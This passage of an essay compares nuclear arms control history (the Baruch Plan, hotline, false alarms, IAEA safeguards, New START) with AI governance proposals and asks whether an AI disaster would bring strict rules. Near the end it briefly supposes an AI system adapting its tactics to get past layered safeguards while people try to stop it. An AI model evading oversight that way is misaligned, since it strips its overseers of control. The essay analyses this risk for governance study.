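The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described a more general version of this problem in 2020. Suppose *a* is the least access that one country needs to be confident that its rival isn't cheating, and *b* is the most access that the rival can allow without making itself easier to attack. They can agree only if

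a ≤ b

In 1946 an agreement to control nuclear weapons needed extensive monitoring, because a few hidden bombs could decide a war. But the Soviet Union could safely accept very little, because a list of its atomic sites could also serve as a list of targets. The Soviet Union had reason to fear an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how several American generals and newspaper columnists of the late 1940s favoured attacking it before it had a bomb. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

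By the autumn of 1946 Soviet diplomats could see that they appeared to oppose any inspection. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, which kept the veto. The commission nevertheless adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Truman Library, 1947). But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, which effectively ended it. In June 1947 the Soviet Union made a more detailed proposal for inspections, but it would have left mines and factories in national hands, the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had rejected at the start.

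### Could they have agreed?

Historians disagree about whether any agreement was possible. In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, a 1996 essay, James Chace argues that Washington and Moscow might well have reached one if Truman had followed the advice of Henry Stimson, his secretary of war. In September 1945 Stimson suggested approaching the Soviet Union directly, before any debate at the UN. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and lock away those it had, provided the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped work on the bomb.

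Stimson's idea avoided the worst feature of the Baruch Plan, because both sides would have stopped at the same time. But it provided no way to check that the Soviet Union had stopped, and Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb the month before.

In a 2005 account, the Carnegie Endowment blamed both governments for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Stalin wouldn't accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might preserve the American lead, and Truman and Baruch wouldn't compromise. The account exaggerates in describing Stalin as close to having his own bomb, since the first Soviet test was in August 1949.

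Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Baruch was vain and poorly informed, and American policy was muddled, but a better negotiator would still have faced a Soviet leader who wanted a bomb and American officials who thought they could stay ahead for many years. A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Zaidi and Dafoe think only a very different history could have led to agreement, such as one in which Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating successors took over.

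They admit that they know much less about the Soviet side, but papers from Stalin's archive support their account. David Holloway reviews these papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He finds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid close attention to the wording of UN resolutions, but he doesn't take this as a sign that they wanted a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his. Gromyko was defending a policy he had helped carry out, so his word isn't decisive, but it fits what Stalin did.

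Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right about 1946. Stimson's approach is harder to dismiss because nobody offered it to Stalin, though he would most likely have accepted it in public and kept working on a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI governance researchers usually treat the Baruch Plan as a cautionary tale.

### The Cuban missile crisis

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and missiles. In October an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade.

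The two leaders could communicate only slowly. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy sent urgent telegrams by bicycle messenger. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a long letter offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. It took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a tougher letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers couldn't tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control of his government.

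Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter, and his brother Robert privately told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed. On 28 October Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on the radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomats.

People often credit the crisis with two agreements in the following year, the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both ideas were older:

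| | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | The US proposes fast communications in April 1962, within a plan for general disarmament that has little chance | The US proposes it separately in December, Moscow accepts in April 1963, and it opens on 30 August |
| Test ban | Talks begin in 1958. In August 1962 the US and Britain offer to ban all tests except those underground, without inspectors, and Moscow refuses | Khrushchev accepts a ban of this kind on 2 July 1963, and the three governments sign it on 5 August |

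The Cuban missile crisis contributed more to the creation of the hotline than to the test ban. Slow communication in October 1962 had shown both leaders why they needed a direct line. The line also cost almost nothing and did not require either side to reveal secrets. It was a teleprinter link rather than the red telephone shown in films, because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give the reader time to think.

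A disagreement about inspections had held up the test ban for years. Instruments outside a country can detect an explosion in the air, but in the early 1960s they couldn't reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to visit suspicious sites. After the crisis Khrushchev offered up to three visits a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven. By the spring of 1963 the talks were stuck again, which suggests that fear of war was not enough to produce an agreement.

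The two sides resolved this by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They could have done so in August 1962, two months before the United States discovered the missiles in Cuba. The crisis probably made both leaders more eager to show they could agree on something, but they had other reasons too. Radioactive fallout from tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth, both countries had just finished large series of tests, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which wanted its own bomb.

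The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout from nuclear tests but didn't slow the arms race much. France and China refused to sign, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

A hotline between the leaders wouldn't have removed every danger of October 1962, because it would have been of little use when one of them couldn't reach his own officers. On 27 October American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the submarine's captain apparently never got the message. Crew members gave different accounts of how close he came to firing.

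### Three false alarms

As missiles replaced bombers, leaders had less time to decide whether a warning was real. A missile from the other side's territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less than half that. Between 1979 and 1983, warning systems reported three large attacks or salvos that did not exist:

| Date | What went wrong | What exposed the error | What changed |
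|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A recorded exercise got into the live warning computers at North American air defence headquarters (NORAD) | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | NORAD built a separate site for tests and exercises |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar put false missile counts into messages from NORAD | The counts changed erratically, command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors showed nothing | NORAD altered its test messages and added automatic checks for errors |
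| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles | The duty officer doubted that an attack would start with five missiles, and radar later saw nothing | Engineers revised the software and later compared the readings with those of another satellite in a different orbit |

A faulty chip caused a false attack warning in 1980 because of how NORAD tested its communications. NORAD constantly sent other command posts messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some zeros with twos, so the displays showed 2 missiles, then 220, then none. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD later changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings.

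Several independent sensors help a great deal. If two systems each give a false alarm one hour in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same hour only once in a million hours. But the 1979 error was in the computers that combined the sensor reports, so all the main American command posts saw the same false attack. More satellites wouldn't have prevented that. To identify the error, people had to telephone the warning sites and ask what they could see.

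The Soviet alarm is more worrying, because the first check was one man's judgement. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction before he could be sure it was one, and later put the odds that he was right at about even. His superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook, and the Soviet Union kept the episode secret. It became public only in the 1990s, and much of the account relies on the memories of Petrov and his commander.

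These were near misses because a warning system failed and somebody had to stop the error from spreading, but no leader is known to have prepared to fire. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later recalled that an aide once woke him with a report of an attack, and that he was about to call Carter when he got another call saying it was a false alarm. Historians aren't certain which false alarm he was remembering.

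### Promises to warn each other

The two governments had already promised to share news of such events. In September 1971 they signed an agreement on accidents, which followed from the same talks that produced the first limits on missiles. Each government agreed to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches, and to notify the other at once in three situations:

- an accident or unauthorised act that could set off a nuclear weapon
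- an unidentified object on its missile-warning system
- signs that someone was interfering with its warning system or communications.

In all three cases, the duty applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government decided that for itself. Each government also had to announce in advance any test missile that would fly beyond its borders towards the other country.

This left governments free to stay silent about many false alarms. Moscow learned of the 1979 alarm from the American press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter to complain. Four years later, his successors didn't tell Washington about a Soviet false alarm. An American official could argue that the 1979 error created no risk of war because it was cleared up in six minutes, and a Soviet official could say the same about the 1983 one. Governments are especially reluctant to disclose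 faults that would embarrass them or reveal how their warning systems work.

Routine messages worked better. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted. The centres opened in 1988, with staff on duty around the clock to exchange messages in standard formats. Leaders still had the hotline for crises, while the centres handled routine but necessary information, such as when and where a test missile would fly or which weapons were moving to another base.

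A country can give notice of a launch a day ahead without admitting a mistake, and the other side can check the notice by watching the launch. But the notice has to reach the people monitoring the radar. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the warning never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, the first known time this had happened in a real alert.

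### How inspectors account for nuclear material

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments returned to inspection, which Lilienthal's consultants had rejected, but applied it to a more limited problem. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) traces the path from the 1946 proposals to President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which led to the IAEA. The agency, which opened in 1957, checked that countries with civilian nuclear technology weren't diverting material to weapons, but owned no mines or factories itself.

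The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a much bigger job. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In return they could have civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. This is unfair, as many of the other countries still complain, but it didn't require the countries with bombs to disarm first, which avoided the dispute that had defeated the 1946 Baruch Plan. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

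Safeguards work like an audit. A plant operator records all the plutonium or uranium that enters and leaves, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. After each stocktaking they calculate the material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If everyone measured perfectly, the answer would be zero unless someone had lost or taken material. But every measurement has some error, so inspectors need to know how large a gap is suspicious. The IAEA's reference amount for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that loss, with a 5 percent chance of a false accusation, the typical error in the calculation (its standard deviation) must be no more than about

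8 ÷ 3.3 = 2.4 kg

Measurement error is manageable for a small laboratory. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel could handle 8,000 kg of it a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the typical error is 80 kg, and inspectors could be confident of detecting a loss only if it reached about 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs. Taking stock every month would lower that threshold to about 22 kg, which is still too much. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and they stay permanently at the biggest plants.

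### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors can accurately verify the nuclear material a country declares and still miss a secret weapons program. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha during the 1980s, where they checked the declared material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb elsewhere on the same site and in secret plants around the country.

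Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors much wider powers, which also helped to expose its biological weapons. In June 1991 a team tried to enter a military base near Fallujah and saw trucks leaving by another exit. The inspectors chased and photographed them while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then largely abandoned them as inefficient, so few people had been looking for them. Iraq had hidden a factory that used a publicly known and outdated method, rather than the unknown principles that had worried Lilienthal's consultants.

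The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections, but it first tried to use that right to look for an undeclared site in North Korea in 1993. Its analysis of samples had suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused, and although the measurements had worked, nobody could make it let the inspectors in. It later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

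In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for broader inspections. Countries that adopt it must declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and production of specialised equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, because enriching uranium leaves microscopic traces that are very hard to clean up.

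The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is least effective in the countries most suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. Iran, for example, signed it in 2003 and applied it for two periods without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021.

Governments can check for nuclear weapons programs because bombs need unusual materials. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy uses a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials found unevenly around the world. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either has usually required large, distinctive buildings. The main wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about half a mile long. Reactors give off heat, and plants that extract plutonium release gases that instruments can sometimes detect far away.

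This advantage has shrunk. Modern centrifuges use much less space and electricity than the wartime plants, so a country can hide an enrichment plant in an ordinary industrial building or, as Iran did at Fordow, inside a mountain. Western intelligence agencies found Fordow before it was finished, but largely through ordinary spying. The nuclear case doesn't show whether anything in AI is as rare and visible as enriched uranium.

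### After New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their own arsenals in 1972, once satellites could count missile silos and submarines without the other country's permission. A 1987 treaty banned a whole class of missile and introduced on-site inspections. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of such agreements with the sharp fall in both stockpiles since the Cold War. Its end also deserves much of the credit, because it removed the main reason for having so many weapons.

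New START, signed in 2010, was the last of the series. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images can be used to count missiles but don't show how many warheads are inside each one, so the treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year. During some of these, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The two sides also exchanged thousands of notices a year through the centres they had set up in 1987.

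New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree on Need for New Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2026) reports that Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to them, without verification, for a year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he apparently never gave a formal answer.

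New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. That day, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. He wants China to take part. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China, which has more than 600 warheads, refuses. Axios reported that American and Russian officials had discussed informally observing New START's limits for at least six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said it was hard to imagine an informal extension. The two countries did agree to restart high-level talks between their militaries, which had stopped in 2021.

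The Kremlin said in February that both sides saw a need for early negotiations. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives. On 16 November, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that Matthew Whitaker, the American ambassador to NATO, thought a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible. Such a treaty would be much harder to reach than the one that lapsed, because its limits would either require China to accept a permanent disadvantage or let it build several hundred more warheads.

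## What comparative studies say about carrying these lessons to AI

Nuclear history dominates proposals for preventing AI catastrophes and managing rivalry between the countries that build AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, examines how researchers use it. Hatz searched two large indexes of academic publications, along with preprints and the web, and then followed up the reference lists. She kept English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out those that made no recommendations for AI or barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory. That gave her 43 works in four problem areas:

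| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The first bomb and the first plans to control it | Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so AI developers shouldn't count on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the end |
| International security | The arms race and deterrence | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and better safety can tempt them to deploy sooner |
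| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors might be able to verify limits on AI if they keep track of computer chips |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation and insurance of power plants | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set threshold |

The work on domestic safety was the most optimistic. Researchers were much more doubtful about an "IAEA for AI" because software is harder to monitor than uranium and the IAEA has often struggled to enforce its own rules.

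Hatz argues that researchers use nuclear history in three ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what is likely to fail, and use the history to get radical ideas heard. The physicist Niels Bohr, for instance, took a radical idea, international control of atomic energy, to both Churchill and Roosevelt. Hatz is responding to critics who often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare.

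This is a fair reply, but the three uses aren't equally well supported. Bess's stories, like history, can get people to consider radical ideas, and history adds only that serious people once considered them. A warning from history depends on similarity more than Hatz suggests. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning about AI only if whatever caused it is also present now.

Her selection rules probably favour the analogy too, since a writer who thinks nuclear history has little to offer is unlikely to draw detailed recommendations from it. She also searched only in English, which leaves out most of what Chinese researchers have written about the same history.

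People compare AI to many things besides nuclear weapons. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a report by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) dates the report to 2023 and reports that dozens of papers on the subject have followed. Maas sorts the analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Each analogy makes some policies look more natural than others. People who see AI as a strategic weapon will worry about proliferation, while those who see it as a product will turn to product safety law, which can miss risks that arise before a company sells anything.

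Such framing has a limited effect on people's opinions. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The second group was more interested in public-health measures, but most people in both groups still preferred law and order.

Writers can also use the same history to support opposite policies. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on atomic energy and argues for federal rules that would secure American leadership in AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as models for a "pause button" on AI development worldwide. The disagreement is mainly about goals, and more nuclear history won't settle it.

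### Asilomar as a test case

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, listed six features that made work on AI safety look unlikely to succeed and checked whether the biologists of 1975 had faced them too. If the biologists had succeeded despite those features, the features would be less discouraging for AI safety.

Four of the six matched reasonably well. The biologists faced a fairly new danger that was hard to assess and potentially too serious to learn about by trial and error, and most of their precautions were useful only if the danger was real. The other two didn't match. Many leading biologists were worried in 1975, whereas few leading AI researchers were working on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while people working on AI safety were mostly preparing for dangers at least 15 years away.

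Both differences have since shrunk. Some of the most famous AI researchers now warn of disaster, and AI systems have started to cause serious incidents. In these respects Asilomar is a better comparison for AI than it was when Grace studied it.

Asilomar's success is harder to judge because the danger turned out to be close to nonexistent. Grace illustrates why the severity of the danger matters with an example in which a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better precautions halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions prevent half of them, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. The record doesn't show whether the biologists would have stopped a whole field of research if it had threatened civilisation.

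Grace also found that scientists tended to think other people's experiments were riskier than their own. Robert Pollack, whose objection led Paul Berg to shelve his experiment, said he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if his own work had been at stake. This is a good reason to have outsiders judge risky research, probably in any field.

Grace's evidence on companies is more encouraging than Berg's fear that rules come too late once business dominates a field. The federal guidelines didn't bind companies, but she reports that companies followed them more rigorously than most universities did. Companies had more money for safety and good reasons to avoid an accident. But the guidelines mostly covered how to work safely, and an AI company would find it much harder to comply with a request to give up its best product.

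The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, published Grace's study, so it had a stake in finding that early warnings can work. MIRI's *New report* (2015) cautions that nobody had independently vetted the conclusions. Grace doesn't oversell them, noting that Asilomar's actions look effective partly because people later singled them out as important.

### AI compared with nuclear technology and biology

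The useful question about each feature is which lesson depends on it. The table draws on the comparative studies and on the cases in earlier sections:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Biology | Advanced AI | Effect on the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Weak, since one vial can grow into a large stock | Many advanced chips to train a model, far fewer to run it | Strengthens the case for controlling materials during training, weakens it afterwards |
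| Detectability | Radiation, heat, large plants | Dangerous work can look like ordinary research | Data centres are easy to see, but the work inside them isn't | Weakens the case for relying on IAEA-style inspection |
| Number of actors | Nine countries with bombs, about 30 with power reactors | Thousands of laboratories | A few leading developers, many users and imitators | Strengthens Asilomar's lesson that a small group can agree quickly, while the leaders stay ahead |
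| Commercial value | None for bombs, moderate for power | High for medicines, low for the riskiest experiments | Very high, often for the same systems that could do harm | Weakens the lesson that people will pause voluntarily |
| Speed | Years to build a plant, minutes for a missile to arrive | Days or weeks for an outbreak to grow | Months between models, seconds for a running system to act | Strengthens the case for setting up emergency powers and contacts beforehand |
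| Ease of copying | Hard, since every bomb needs more material | Easy for microbes, harder for skills | Very easy for anyone who has the files | Weakens non-proliferation, strengthens the H5N1 lesson about deciding before publication |
| Attribution | Fallout often points to its source | Often disputed | Depends on digital records, many of them held by companies | Weakens Chernobyl's lesson that outsiders will find out, strengthens Sverdlovsk's about preserving records |
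| Can the hazard adapt? | No | Yes, by evolution | Possibly, by changing tactics while people try to stop it | Weakens lessons from fixed barriers in reactors, strengthens the mirror-life warning about built-in containment |

The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) notes that fission requires rare materials, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Controls on chips could therefore delay the training of a dangerous model but do much less about one that someone has already published. Hatz reports that some of the main advocates of chip controls accept this limit and acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they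 aren't radioactive.

The best precedent for governing an AI model may change over time. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style international governance could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering are a better precedent. A new model could start in the first group and move to the second when its developer publishes the weights or when cheaper chips make it accessible to many more people.

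Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), argue that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. They point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI increases gradually. A treaty can ban the first bomb, but the place to draw a line for AI is much less obvious, and any line would need redrawing as the technology improved. They are right about most uses of AI, such as medical software or hiring. Their advice helps less with a general-purpose system that gets out of control, because such a system may not belong to any one sector.

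Makrehchi concludes that rules for AI must work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow. Treaties are slow to negotiate, but once agreed they can be quick to use. The hotline between Washington and Moscow took months to agree on and then let leaders exchange messages in minutes.

The last row of the table matters for how much anyone can rely on backup safeguards. Two independent missile-warning systems rarely fail together, because false alarms have accidental causes, such as sunlight on clouds, that are unlikely to affect both. An AI system trained to overcome obstacles might find a way past both safeguards, in which case the second would add little.

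### Would an AI disaster lead to strict rules?

Many people expect a warning shot to make governments take AI seriously. A forum post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, argues this by analogy to Three Mile Island. No deaths were conclusively linked to that accident, yet the post says it led to rules so expensive that building new American reactors stopped making sense. The post predicts that politicians and the media would turn on the industry in the same way if a technology company's AI killed many people.

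The argument needs a definition of a disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a threshold of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which it describes as consistent with both China's disaster relief plan and California's AI safety law. For such an event to produce strict and useful regulation, four things have to happen:

1. The public and politicians notice it.
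2. They blame AI, or the people who built it.
3. Governments respond with rules aimed at the cause.
4. The rules last.

A chain of four steps like this is less likely than it sounds. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent (0.8⁴).

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the first step in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that worse could happen, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. An AI-driven attack that cut off a city's power would qualify. An AI system that helped thousands of criminals steal small amounts might do as much damage without ever becoming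 a single news story. Experts also define loss of control over AI in different ways, so they might disagree about whether it had happened. Governments can also hide an event, as the Soviet Union did for months after Sverdlovsk.

Blame is even harder to assign. One reply to the post describes a hypothetical case in which a nuclear warhead goes off in a city. Some experts suspect that an AI system hacked the controls, while others suspect terrorists, human hackers or an accident. A year later the evidence points to AI, but some experts still disagree, the public is unsure, and nobody knows which AI it was. Even when a system is clearly involved, people can blame the customer who misused it or the company whose security was weak. Blame is easiest to assign when a company has sold a product under its own name and the product itself does the damage. The way people talk about AI may also affect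 whom they blame. Making Science Public cites a 2026 article by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight ways of describing AI as if it were human. A headline about a system that "went rogue" could draw attention away from whoever released it.

The third step often goes wrong because governments act before they know the cause. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, many suspected a bomb. A commission led by Vice President Al Gore called for better security, and in October Congress passed a law that included several of its recommendations. Investigators concluded in 2000 that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded. In another reply to the forum post, a commenter raises a similar worry about AI, that Congress would write rules that made sense to Congress but might accidentally outlaw promising safety work or push research in a more dangerous direction.

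Governments respond better to disasters when someone has already worked out what to do. Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a strict law within 18 months of the *Exxon Valdez* disaster in 1989. Birkland also found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, because seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready. In his account, a disaster mainly gives such groups a chance to advance their proposals. By that standard, governments are better prepared for an AI incident than they were a few years ago, since many researchers and some legislators have drafted rules, though they don't agree on which ones to adopt.

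Rules can also fade, or never fully take effect. The 1996 aviation law told the Federal Aviation Administration to certify the companies that screened passengers, but the agency still hadn't finished the rule by 11 September 2001. Several people in the forum discussion pointed out that strict rules in one country might also push the work abroad or into secret projects.

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than the post assumes. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the time of the accident in 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. The accident brought stricter rules and higher costs, but it didn't start the decline in orders. It also didn't lead to restrictions on nuclear weapons, which suggests that governments may regulate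 military AI lightly even if they restrict civilian AI.

### The objection from COVID-19

The post responds to the well-known objection that governments did little to prevent the next pandemic even after COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted the whole world, so there is little reason to expect them to respond better to AI.

The post's answer is that a pandemic is a natural event, so there is no industry to blame. But whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is still disputed. Replies to the post list other differences. The United States can make its own reactors safer by itself, but it needs other countries' help to prevent pandemics. Restricting an industry costs the government less up front than preparing for an outbreak. The anti-nuclear movement was large and organised in 1979, while no comparable movement was demanding pandemic preparation in 2020.

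COVID-19 also fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event poorly, because it lasted for years and hurt people everywhere. He and several colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the concept needed refining for long crises. An AI disaster that unfolded in one week in one city would be more like Three Mile Island, while a slow one with a disputed cause would be more like the pandemic. The objection is therefore strongest against the view that a large number of deaths guarantees a response. It also understates what governments did, since they amended the International Health Regulations and adopted a Pandemic Agreement, although the agreement isn't in force.

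A formal model gives another reason to doubt warning shots. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies developers racing to deploy a very powerful AI first. A simplified version shows the idea. Let V be the value of winning the race, S the value of losing it, and D the cost of a disaster, which falls on everyone. Suppose your system has a chance p of being safe and your rival's has a chance q. The gain from deploying first instead of letting the rival do so is

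pV − (1 − p)D − [qS − (1 − q)D] = pV − qS + (p − q)D

If both systems are equally safe, the last term disappears, and so does D. So a warning shot that convinces everyone that disasters are worse than they had thought doesn't slow the race. If each developer thinks its own system is safer, such a warning shot speeds the race up. With V = 100, S = 0, p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the gain from going first rises from 100 to 190 when D rises from 100 to 1,000.

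This describes well how a developer might reason after a rival's accident, but it assumes that if one side holds back, the other will go ahead. If both could agree to stop and check that the other had stopped, D would matter a great deal, because stopping would avoid the risk altogether. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* accepts that a disaster could change the race if it were bad enough to make governments impose liability or share out the winner's profits. In the model, then, fear alone isn't enough to change the race, and the outcome depends on how governments respond.

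One participant in the forum discussion thought a warning shot could plausibly either delay or hasten very powerful AI, and doubted that it would make a civilisation that was handling the problem badly handle it well. This view seems closer to the evidence than the post's confident title. A sudden disaster clearly traceable to one company would probably bring new rules quickly, but whether they addressed the right danger would depend largely on what people had prepared beforehand.

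### The missing cases

All these comparisons rely on cases that people remember, and people remember them for reasons that distort the lessons. Suppose half of all voluntary research pauses hold. If 90 percent of the successful ones become well known but only 30 percent of the failures do, then

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent

of the famous pauses will be successes. Anyone who studied only those would be much too optimistic. For disasters the bias probably runs the other way, because an accident that nearly happened and led to nothing rarely gets a book.

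Near misses can easily stay out of public view. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 would have stayed in company memos if the same thing hadn't happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed was secret for years, and there may be others that nobody has disclosed. Quiet successes are just as hard to find, because when a laboratory's safety officer talks a colleague out of a dangerous experiment, there is usually nothing to study.

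This problem is more serious for disasters that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to study one that did. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot an "anthropic shadow". Makrehchi finds it reassuring that societies have eventually absorbed every technological upheaval so far, but a long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, at least for dangers that could have ended human life.

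Even a complete list of cases might be too short to show which features of a crisis shaped the response. The eight features in the table above allow 256 combinations even if each is reduced to a yes-or-no question, and there are perhaps a dozen well-documented crises. Three Mile Island and COVID-19 differ in their cause, duration, geography, cost and politics, so comparing the two can't show which difference explains the response. The cases also influenced each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. Nuclear operators modelled their world association on the American institute founded after Three Mile Island, and flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 knew about Asilomar.

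### Deciding from few cases

Despite these faults, waiting for more data is not safe, because officials will have to respond to the next AI incident with whatever they know. They will make comparisons whether or not researchers approve. Hatz similarly argues for continuing to study the nuclear analogy because policymakers already use it.

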